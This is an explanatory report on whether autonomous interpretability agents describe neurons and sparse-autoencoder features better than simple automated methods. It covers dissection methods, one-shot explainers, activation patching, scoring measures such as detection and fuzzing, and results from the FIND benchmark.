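# Do autonomous interpretability agents beat simple automated baselines?

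## What is being compared: units, descriptions, agents and simple methods

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs its own experiments on another neural network and then describes, in ordinary words, what some part of that network does. Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They first did this by hand, one part at a time, but a modern network has far too many parts for that, so they automated much of the work. Most of the automatic methods are simple. Some match a part to a word on a list, some fit a small linear model, and some show a language model a fixed set of evidence and take its first answer. Agents, which date from 2023, usually cost more to run, so the case for them depends on whether their descriptions are better and on what makes them better.

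### The parts, and why anyone wants them in words

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to get its activation on that input. In an image network, "neuron" usually means a channel, which has one activation for each region of the picture. In a language model, the neurons are in the MLP layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so each neuron has an activation at every token. If a neuron in an image network is active on pictures of table lamps and on little else, "table lamps" is a reasonable description of it.

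*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that a single neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, because models store concepts as combinations of neurons and so fit in far more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no short phrase describes everything it activates on.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first model's activations through a very wide hidden layer, in which only a few entries may be non-zero at a time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) studied SAEs with up to 131,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 were active at once. Each entry is an SAE feature and corresponds to a direction in the original model's activations. Features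 tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but training identifies each one only by a number.

Larger structures also need describing. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token's position to another's, and a circuit is a set of heads and MLP layers that together carry out one task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. It studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attributes most of this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. In this report, "unit" means any single part being described, whether a neuron, an SAE feature,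 an attention head or an MLP layer.

People can search, sort and check text descriptions of neurons, which they cannot do with a column of activations. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues used descriptions to find neurons that still responded to human faces in networks trained on images with the faces blurred. They also made an image classifier more robust by deleting neurons whose descriptions mentioned text in the picture. OpenAI had a larger aim in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which was to catch safety problems such as dishonesty inside a model before and after its release. These uses depend on the descriptions being right. A description such as "active on table lamps" can be tested because it predicts how the neuron will respond to any image.

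### Matching a unit to concepts

The first automatic method for describing neurons came from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method runs the network on every image and records where each unit is active. For each unit it sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations, which turns every image into a mask of the places where the unit is unusually active. It then compares those masks with the labelled regions for each concept:

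IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the labelled region) ÷ (pixels in either one)

Both counts run over the whole dataset. Suppose a unit's masks cover 100,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 300,000, and 40,000 pixels fall in both. The intersection over union (IoU) is then 40,000 ÷ 360,000, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count anything above 0.04 as a match and label the unit with its best-scoring concept. The label can only be a concept in Broden. For one unit that a human annotator had described as "horizontal lines", the method returned "crosswalk".

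Hernandez and colleagues dropped the fixed list. Their method, MILAN, starts from a unit's exemplars, meaning the inputs that activate it most strongly: in this case 15 images, each with a mask over the active region. They collected exemplars for 20,000 units from seven vision models, asked three people to describe each set, and trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. A captioner trained this way drifts towards safe, generic phrases, so MILAN does not simply output the likeliest caption. It takes a pool of candidates and picks the description d that maximises

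log p(d | exemplars) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term penalizes phrases that people would use for almost any unit. One neuron in the MILAN paper is active on grass with animals nearby and inactive on grass alone. MILAN labeled it "grass around animals", which a list of single words could not supply. MILAN's weakness is its training data, because the captioner sometimes fails badly on unfamiliar material. For example, it described brass instruments as noodle dishes.

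*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) went back to a list of concepts but removed the need for labelled images. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors and gives a picture and its caption similar ones. The method first computes how well each image in a collection matches each entry on the list, which by default is the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's activations on the same images and labels the unit with the word whose pattern of matches is most similar to them. The method needs no training, and it labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in four minutes. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect are both dissection methods, which pick the concept whose presence in a dataset best matches a unit's activations.

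The choice of similarity measure mattered a good deal. Plain cosine similarity did poorly, and Oikarinen and Weng thought this was probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. They chose a measure that concentrates on the images that activate it most. Their next paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), cast doubt on that emphasis. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images that MILAN uses accounted for 0.258% of a neuron's total effect on average, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect mostly relies on accounted for about 1.5%. Even the top tenth of all images accounted for only 31%. A description can therefore fit a neuron's exemplars perfectly and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

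Their remedy was to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. One such explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The predicted activation is the sum of each weight times the probability that its concept is in the image. If an image has a 0.9 chance of containing a snowmobile and a 0.5 chance of containing a ski, those two terms contribute 2.78 × 0.9 + 2.60 × 0.5, or about 3.8. The method estimates the probabilities from labels or with a CLIP-like model, then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the neuron's activations on all the training images. A second pass adds concepts one by one, up to ten, and stops when another concept hardly improves the prediction. Because the fit includes weak activations, it can reveal a second role that isn't visible in the exemplars. For example, one ResNet-50 neuron was most active on snow and skiing, but was also active,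 less strongly, on dog-like animals.

A linear probe predicts one concept from many activations, whereas a linear explanation predicts one unit's activation from many concepts. To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels (say, sentences that are true or false), records a layer's activations on each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Accuracy on new inputs then shows whether the layer carries the information in a form that a linear model can read. Probes take little compute, and they produce no verbal description that could be vague. However, someone has to think of the concept first, and a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information the probe found. In a comparison with agents, probes fit best where the goal is to predict something about the model rather than to describe a unit in words.

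### Showing the evidence to a language model once

For language models, the dominant simple method began with OpenAI's 2023 work, usually cited as Bills et al., which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. OpenAI ran the smaller model on 50,000 pieces of text and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the tokens and activations from the 20 on which that neuron was most active. GPT-4 replied with a short phrase, which was then scored by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on other text. The method is one-shot because GPT-4 writes a single description from a fixed set of evidence and cannot request more examples.

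Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, turned the idea into an open-source pipeline for SAE features, now called Delphi. It records the features' activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, it then selects 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens, and prompts an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) for an interpretation. The researchers put the price at $200 per million features.

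The description depends heavily on which 40 snippets go into the prompt. When Paulo and colleagues used only the most strongly activating ones, the descriptions were specific but did not cover the other inputs that activate the feature. Sampling evenly across weak and strong activations could produce descriptions too broad to be informative. A one-shot method fixes this trade-off in advance, in the same way for every feature.

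A method can use more computation per description without being an agent. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, does this for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An explainer model writes 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron, from varying selections of exemplars. A second, fine-tuned model scores each candidate by how well it predicts activations on text the explainer has not seen, and the team keeps the highest-scoring one. In one example, the scores of five candidates for a single neuron ranged from 0.01, for a phrase about technical information and official documentation, to 0.86, for a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The team also fine-tuned explainers on the winning descriptions, so that a small model learned to write similar ones.

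The method cost about $0.046 per neuron, roughly 230 times Delphi's price per feature. Choi and colleagues also found that the best score rises with the number of candidates, following a power law almost exactly, so they can forecast the score a larger budget would achieve. An agent therefore has to compete with sampling many candidates and keeping the best, as well as with a single cheap prompt.

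### What an agent does differently

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) introduced the term "automated interpretability agent" and the distinction still used to separate agents from the methods above. Earlier systems captioned data that someone had already selected, whereas an agent generates its own data. It picks inputs, runs the unit on them, reads the results, and revises its hypothesis until it is ready to answer. MAIA, the best-known agent for vision models, works the same way.

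*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an unusually explicit version of the loop. Its agent, HyVE, observes a component and proposes a short claim about its role. Before testing the claim, HyVE writes down what the claim predicts, how it will run the test, and which result would count against the claim. It then writes and runs the code and returns a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the refuted claim goes back into the prompt and HyVE proposes another.

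A method can test its own descriptions without being an agent. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which captions a neuron's exemplars and has GPT-3.5 condense the captions into five candidate descriptions. It then generates ten new images for each candidate and keeps the candidate whose images do best on a score based largely on the neuron's activations. This is an experiment on new data, but the researchers fixed its form beforehand, so a surprising result cannot lead to a different experiment or a sixth candidate.

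The first benefit of choosing inputs freely should be the ability to test ones that ought to leave the unit inactive. For example, the exemplars for the neuron for grass around animals all contain both grass and animals, so "grass", "animals" and "grass around animals" fit them equally well. More exemplars of the same kind will not distinguish these descriptions, but pictures of an empty meadow and of a dog on a sofa will, and an agent with an image generator can produce both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* formalises the standard that a neuron representing a concept should activate on all the inputs that refer to the concept and only on those. Exemplars are weak evidence for both conditions because they leave out inputs that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

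An agent can also add a causal test. OpenAI's method describes which text activates a neuron, but not how the neuron affects the output. Sometimes the effect on the output is easier to describe. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple description in terms of its inputs, but activating it made the model produce words related to reputation.

The usual causal test is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The procedure goes as follows:

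1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved output from the Louvre run.
3. Check whether the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other components.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a component that shifts the answer must carry information that depends on the landmark. Ablation is the cruder alternative and sets a component's output to zero or to an average value. Setting it to zero removes everything the component carried, including information that both prompts share, such as the fact that they are in English.

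A patch that shows no effect is easy to misread. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If a later component needs correct signals from both A and B, restoring A alone changes nothing, so A looks irrelevant. If either signal is enough, spoiling A alone changes nothing. Wang and colleagues found the second case in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over the copying of names when the usual heads were disabled. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that the problem grows with the number of components. In an idealised model of how components can interact, patching one site at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible interactions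 when there are two sites and 71.4% when there are five. An agent that runs one patch, sees no effect and rules the component out may therefore be wrong. A good agent would notice the ambiguity and patch in the other direction, or patch two components together, whereas a fixed pipeline does this only if its designers planned for it.

### Loop, backbone and budget

An agent may produce better descriptions than a one-shot method for at least three reasons: it works in a loop, it runs on a stronger language model (its backbone), or it uses more compute on each unit. OpenAI's first experiments showed the effects of the first two. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neuron's activations on them, and they also rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Transluce's power law clearly shows the effect of the third, since the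 score rises with the number of candidates even though the method runs no experiments.

Write Q(method, backbone, budget) for the average quality of the descriptions. An agent with a strong backbone B and a large budget C then beats a one-shot method with a weaker backbone b and a small budget c by

Q(agent, B, C) − Q(one-shot, b, c)
= [Q(agent, B, C) − Q(one-shot, B, C)]
+ [Q(one-shot, B, C) − Q(one-shot, b, C)]
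+ [Q(one-shot, b, C) − Q(one-shot, b, c)]

The first bracket is the contribution of the loop, the second of the backbone, and the third of the budget. A comparison between a new agent and an older published method measures the sum of all three. That sum may be a good reason to use the agent, but it is poor evidence that autonomous experimentation helps, because the same model and budget might have done as well without the loop.

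A fair baseline gives the one-shot method the agent's backbone and budget, so that the two differ only in procedure. The budget is harder to match than the backbone, partly because cost depends on the backbone. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline, which has no agent loop, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A one-shot method that makes a single call also cannot use up an agent's budget. The rest should go to more exemplars and to many candidate descriptions, with a scorer to choose among them, as Choi and colleagues did. A stricter baseline would also include a fixed set of tests like the one in Describe-and-Dissect. An agent's lead over that baseline would come from its choice of experiments and its revisions, rather than from running experiments at all.

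## How descriptions are scored, and why a too narrow one can score well

Comparing an agent with a one-shot method requires scoring each description, and researchers have done this in many ways. Some show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Others have a language model predict activations from the description, or generate new images from it and record how the neuron responds. The choice of scoring method can determine whether the agent or the one-shot method scores higher. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and tested 18 measures. Only five reliably scored a correct description above both a much narrower and a much broader one.

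### Two lists and a measure

In this framework, every evaluation starts from two lists with one entry per input. The first holds the unit's activations. The second records whether the concept named in the description is present, either as 1 or 0 or as a probability. It can come from dataset labels, human raters or another model. For the second list, OpenAI's 2023 method uses the activations that GPT-4 predicts from the description.

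A measure then compares the two lists. Several measures first need a cut-off, such as the top 5% of activations, above which the unit counts as active. Call the inputs above it the active inputs. Then:

recall = (active inputs that show the concept) ÷ (all active inputs)

precision = (active inputs that show the concept) ÷ (all inputs that show the concept)

IoU = (active inputs that show the concept) ÷ (inputs that are active, show the concept, or both)

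Recall falls when a description is too narrow and precision falls when it is too broad. IoU falls in both cases, and so does F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Two other common measures use the activations as they are, without a cut-off:

MAD = (mean activation on inputs with the concept) − (mean activation on inputs without it)

correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) ÷ (n × σₐ × σ_c)

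MAD stands for mean activation difference. In the second formula, aᵢ is the activation on input i, cᵢ is the concept's entry for that input, ā and c̄ are the means of the two lists, σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations, and n is the number of inputs. Correlation is 1 when one list is an increasing linear function of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the first three measures with a neuron that is active only on pets. The dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three.

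| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, so only IoU scores "pet" above all the others. The most common human evaluation measures recall, because raters see only a neuron's strongest exemplars and judge whether the description fits them. They never see the bear or the flamingo, so they have no reason to score "animal" below "pet".

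### Deleting and adding labels

To check measures on a larger scale, the researchers took the concept that best fits each unit and altered its labels. The Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The researchers ran both tests on real units in eight image and language settings, and again on simulated units that match a concept exactly.

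Here are the results on real units for ten of the 18 measures:

| Measure | Units with a lower score after deleting labels | Units with a lower score after adding labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
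| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |

AUC is the chance that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve as the cut-off for the concept value changes. Of the 18 measures, two gave inconclusive results and eleven failed.

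The failure of top-and-random correlation affects a lot of published work. OpenAI's 2023 score and several later scores for SAE features compute correlation on a sample that is half strongest exemplars and half random text. This saves money, because most random text leaves a unit inactive. But the score then depends mostly on the exemplars, as recall does, so a measure that otherwise passes both tests often misses a description that is too broad.

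Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results on image classes when they used real subcategories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, instead of deleting labels at random. Random deletion could be a poor imitation of a real narrow description, which leaves out cats rather than a random half of all pets. MAD fell for 52% of units with the real subcategories, compared with 58% under random deletion, and correlation fell for all units in both tests.

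A measure can pass both tests and still be poor, so the researchers also scored units with known functions, mostly output neurons that each stand for one class. They paired every unit with every candidate description and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation did best, with 0.88, while MAD got 0.70 and top-and-random correlation got 0.66. Cosine similarity came second, but adding 1 to every activation made its ranking of the pairs almost worthless in one network, even though this doesn't change what a unit detects. The order of the measures is less certain than the test failures, because the failures follow from the arithmetic, while the order comes mostly from output neurons, whose functions are more clear-cut than those of hidden neurons.

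### What happens when the concept is rare

Most of the failures come from rarity. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 images show animals, 100 of those 200 show pets, and 50 of those 100 show dogs. The neuron has an activation of 1 on every image of a pet and 0 on every other image.

| Description | Recall | Precision | AUC | MAD | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
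| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The description "dog" misses half of the images that activate the neuron, yet it loses only 0.005 on MAD. The mean activation is 1 on images with dogs and 50 ÷ 9,950, or 0.005, on images without them. The second mean includes the 50 pets that the description misses, but it stays low because the other 9,900 images don't activate the neuron. If half of the 10,000 images showed pets, and half of those showed dogs, the mean on images without dogs would be 2,500 ÷ 7,500, and "dog" would score only 0.67.

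AUC, by contrast, barely penalizes descriptions that are too broad. "Animal" scores 0.995 because the 100 animals that aren't pets are a tiny share of the 9,900 inactive images. Correlation and IoU heavily penalize descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, however rare the concept is. The weaknesses of the other metrics are even greater for SAE features, because these are often active on far less than 1% of text.

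MAD scores "pet" slightly higher than "dog" when the neuron responds equally to all pets, but the narrow description can score higher when the responses are uneven. Suppose the activation is 1 on dogs and 0.6 on cats, with 50 of each. "Dog" then scores about 0.997 on MAD and "pet" only 0.8, because the cats lower the average for "pet". Correlation still ranks the two correctly, with 0.97 for "pet" and 0.86 for "dog".

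Scores that rely on generated images inherently have this weakness. The evaluator generates images from the description, treats them as the images with the concept, and compares them with a background set. Any pets in the background set count as images without the concept, even if the description is "pet", so the second list is missing labels. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers then tend to choose MAD or an inverse form of AUC, which swaps the roles of the two lists, because missing labels barely affect these measures. But the measures also barely change when a description is too narrow. MAIA's own score is closely related to MAD on generated images.

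*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which proposes a way of labelling vision neurons, still scores labels on generated images. It reports a neuron's mean activation on images generated from its label and how well its activations separate those images from random ones. It also reports a correlation on real images, which helps detect labels that are too narrow. Another remedy is to use generated inputs only for precision and measure recall on real data.

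### What exemplars leave out

Descriptions are often too narrow because the method that wrote them was given only examples of the strongest activations, while weaker ones can come from different inputs. Paulo and colleagues give an example from one SAE feature in a language model. From the top exemplars, the explainer wrote about buffers in the sense of things that separate or protect, in chemistry, computing and other areas. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, it added cushions and zones, and also "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. In tests on text from across that range, 93% of passages were classified correctly using the broader description and 74% using the narrower one.

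If the test had used only the strongest activations, the difference would have been hard to see. An evaluator who draws both exemplars and test items from the strongest activations therefore cannot detect the most likely error.

Wider sampling did worse on another feature. The feature's top exemplars led to a sensible description about food and leftovers, which scored 89% accuracy. The description from the wider sample was a vague sentence about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 54%, close to guessing.

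The strongest exemplars can also make a description too broad, because they leave out similar inputs on which the unit stays inactive. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured both errors in descriptions that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4. They randomly picked 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale, about the top 0.6% of all neurons in the model. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered it.

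Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. The neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The standard was strict, since any activation above zero counted. Even so, the F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so among these neurons a higher OpenAI score did not indicate a more accurate description.

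Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong description can get a perfect official score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses five top exemplars and five random passages. The top exemplars all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error affects the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

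Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for the same kind of error without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. For example, if the originals all mention watermelons, the new ones do too. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They studied 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features. Of the 1,347 that scored 0.9 or higher for interpretability under standard automatic scoring, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

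To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. The raters called 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the activating ones, compared with 83% for real activating text. So a description such as "mentions of watermelon" is too broad for the feature, although it fits every exemplar. Only about 6% of the highly rated features were this insensitive, but the researchers had removed features that were rare or needed long contexts, which may have left the simpler ones.

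### Detection and fuzzing

For language models, the two most common scores since 2024 are detection and fuzzing, both from Paulo and colleagues. In detection, a second language model reads the description and a set of passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active somewhere in it. Fuzzing works on single tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the description is about positions in American football, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct and one with "about" marked is wrong. The usual score for both is balanced accuracy:

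balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating items accepted + share of non-activating items rejected)

Chance level is 0.5. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing costs $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper way of running OpenAI's simulation. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

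Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since the scorer could see that a marked "is" was a linking verb, but 0.43 on detection, since almost any passage contains a linking verb. It identified the right tokens but not the contexts in which the feature activates on them.

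Detection with random negatives favors broad descriptions, the opposite of MAD. In the invented example with 10,000 images, "animal" would get a balanced accuracy of 0.995 and "dog" only 0.75. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split in current practice, where slightly narrow descriptions can still do well on scores that use new examples generated from the description, while slightly broad ones can still do well on detection and fuzzing. An agent that writes narrow descriptions could therefore beat a one-shot method on generated inputs but lose to it when the same descriptions are scored by detection.

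The bias towards broad descriptions grows as features become more specific, a problem that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raised about OpenAI's earlier score. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". The description "Tom" gets a perfect score if "Tom" never appears in the data without "Hello" before it. In an informal check with search patterns written by language models, about half of the features had near-perfect descriptions, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying degrees. Detection also doesn't measure whether a description distinguishes one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found over 100 features labelled "plural nouns", each of which can score well with that label.

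Fuzzing also has a problem with how its test items are made. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in activating passages and 3.6 in non-activating ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number used in non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the description. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. Neither of the two models used in those runs relied on the number of marks, although one accepted activating passages less often when the central token, usually the most active one, was unmarked. Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 on such items is weak evidence for a description, because counting marks gives a higher score.

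Repeating a measurement can also change the result. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features after changing one step at a time, and computed the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share near 1 means that the same features keep scoring high. When they only reworded the descriptions, this share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection on the two models, and 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples, the share for detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best features in one sample were no more likely than chance to be the best in another. Average scores over about 250 features changed much less. An agent's lead on a few features, each scored once, may therefore be luck, but a lead averaged over hundreds of features is less likely to be.

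## Functions with known answers: the FIND benchmark

Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a real network, so the scores above can only be indirect. Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by writing their own functions and asking language models to describe what the functions do. Their benchmark, FIND (short for "function interpretation and description"), has 2,275 functions that imitate parts of a network. A model can run a function on any input and see the output, but it can't see the code. FIND was the first test of interpretability agents against a method that runs no experiments. The agents used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2. These models are now several generations old, so the scores don't show how well current agents perform.

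### The functions

Of the 2,275 functions, 1,000 take a number and return a number. They include straight lines, sine waves and square roots, and many have an added complication. About 15% add random noise to the output, and 15% have a corrupted interval, on which the function returns values close to its overall average instead of its normal ones. Another 1,000 functions edit text, for example by reversing a word or replacing a letter, and 70% of these combine operations.

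The remaining 275 functions imitate parts of a language model. The 200 entity functions behave like a neuron that detects a concept. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the word relates to the function's concept, such as chess, plants or road transport. Sixty of them return a high value for either of two concepts. The 75 relation functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital or a gemstone to its colour. Fifty of these have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America.

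Vicuna-13B, an open language model, produces the outputs of these 275 functions. For an entity function, its instructions are to reply 1 if the word relates to the concept and 0 otherwise, and the output is

s = p₁ ÷ (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna assigns to the two replies. The "known answer" is therefore only as good as Vicuna's judgement. On average the functions returned 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. A few were much less clear-cut. The function for hiking returned only 0.38 for its own words, and the one for art returned 0.46 for unrelated words.

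### Two dialogues

In one published dialogue, the hidden concept is road transport. GPT-4 starts with six common words: cat, dog, fish, tree, car and house. The function returns 0.98 for "car" and almost nothing for the others. The second batch has four words for feelings, plus "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001). GPT-4 then hypothesizes that the concept is transport and tests other vehicles. The function returns 0.98 for "bus", 0.13 for "train" and less than 0.001 for "boat". In the last batch, it returns 0.95 for "motorcycle", 0.54 for "scooter" and about 0.001 for "helicopter" and "submarine". GPT-4 describes the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

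The result for "car" prompted GPT-4 to try boats and helicopters, which would separate road transport from transport in general. Its answer is still slightly off. "Ground transportation" includes trains, although "train" returned only 0.13, and "vehicles" leaves out words such as "highway" and "traffic", which GPT-4 never tested. There was also some luck involved, because "car" happened to be among the first six words.

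GPT-4 sometimes collected good data but misread it. One numeric function stays at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs showed the drop (8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7). Yet its description and its code both put the drop between −6 and 0.

### Picking one of three

Code is easy to score because an evaluator can run it and compare the outputs. To score descriptions in words, Schwettmann and colleagues used a "unit test", a software engineering term unrelated to the units of a network. A judge model receives the description and three examples, one from the function itself and two from other functions of the same type, and picks the example that fits the description. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the options might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For entity functions,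 the options are single words. Each function has ten such tests.

A judge that guesses gets a third of them right, which makes middling scores look better than they are. To put guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1, compute

(score − ⅓) ÷ (1 − ⅓)

A score of 0.56 then becomes 0.34, and 0.92 becomes 0.88.

The judge was a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues had fine-tuned for the job. Given the correct descriptions, it picked the right option in at least 95% of tests. But they had trained it on descriptions of the same functions, so its agreement with human judges is better evidence that it works. Its scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.90 on 25 entity functions and 0.89 on 25 relation functions.

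The larger problem is that the test is lenient. The two wrong options usually come from unrelated functions, so "transport", or even "buses", would probably be enough to pick "car" over "Athena" and "GPU". Descriptions that are slightly too broad or too narrow therefore lose few points. Schwettmann and colleagues found a clear sign of this in the relation functions. The models almost never discovered the exceptions, but their descriptions of functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than their descriptions of functions without them. Only two of the ten tests involve the exception, so a description that ignores it can still score 0.8.

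### Agents, exemplars and both

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three methods on the entity and relation functions. The first, agent alone, let the agent choose all its inputs. The second, exemplars alone, gave the agent's language model the function's outputs for ten fixed words and asked for a description. The third started the agent with those ten words and let it continue experimenting. The paper calls the second method MILAN, a name first used for an image captioner trained on human descriptions, but here it refers to a language model that reads words and numbers.

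Here are the unit-test scores:

| Backbone | Entities: agent | Entities: exemplars | Entities: both | Relations: agent | Relations: exemplars | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
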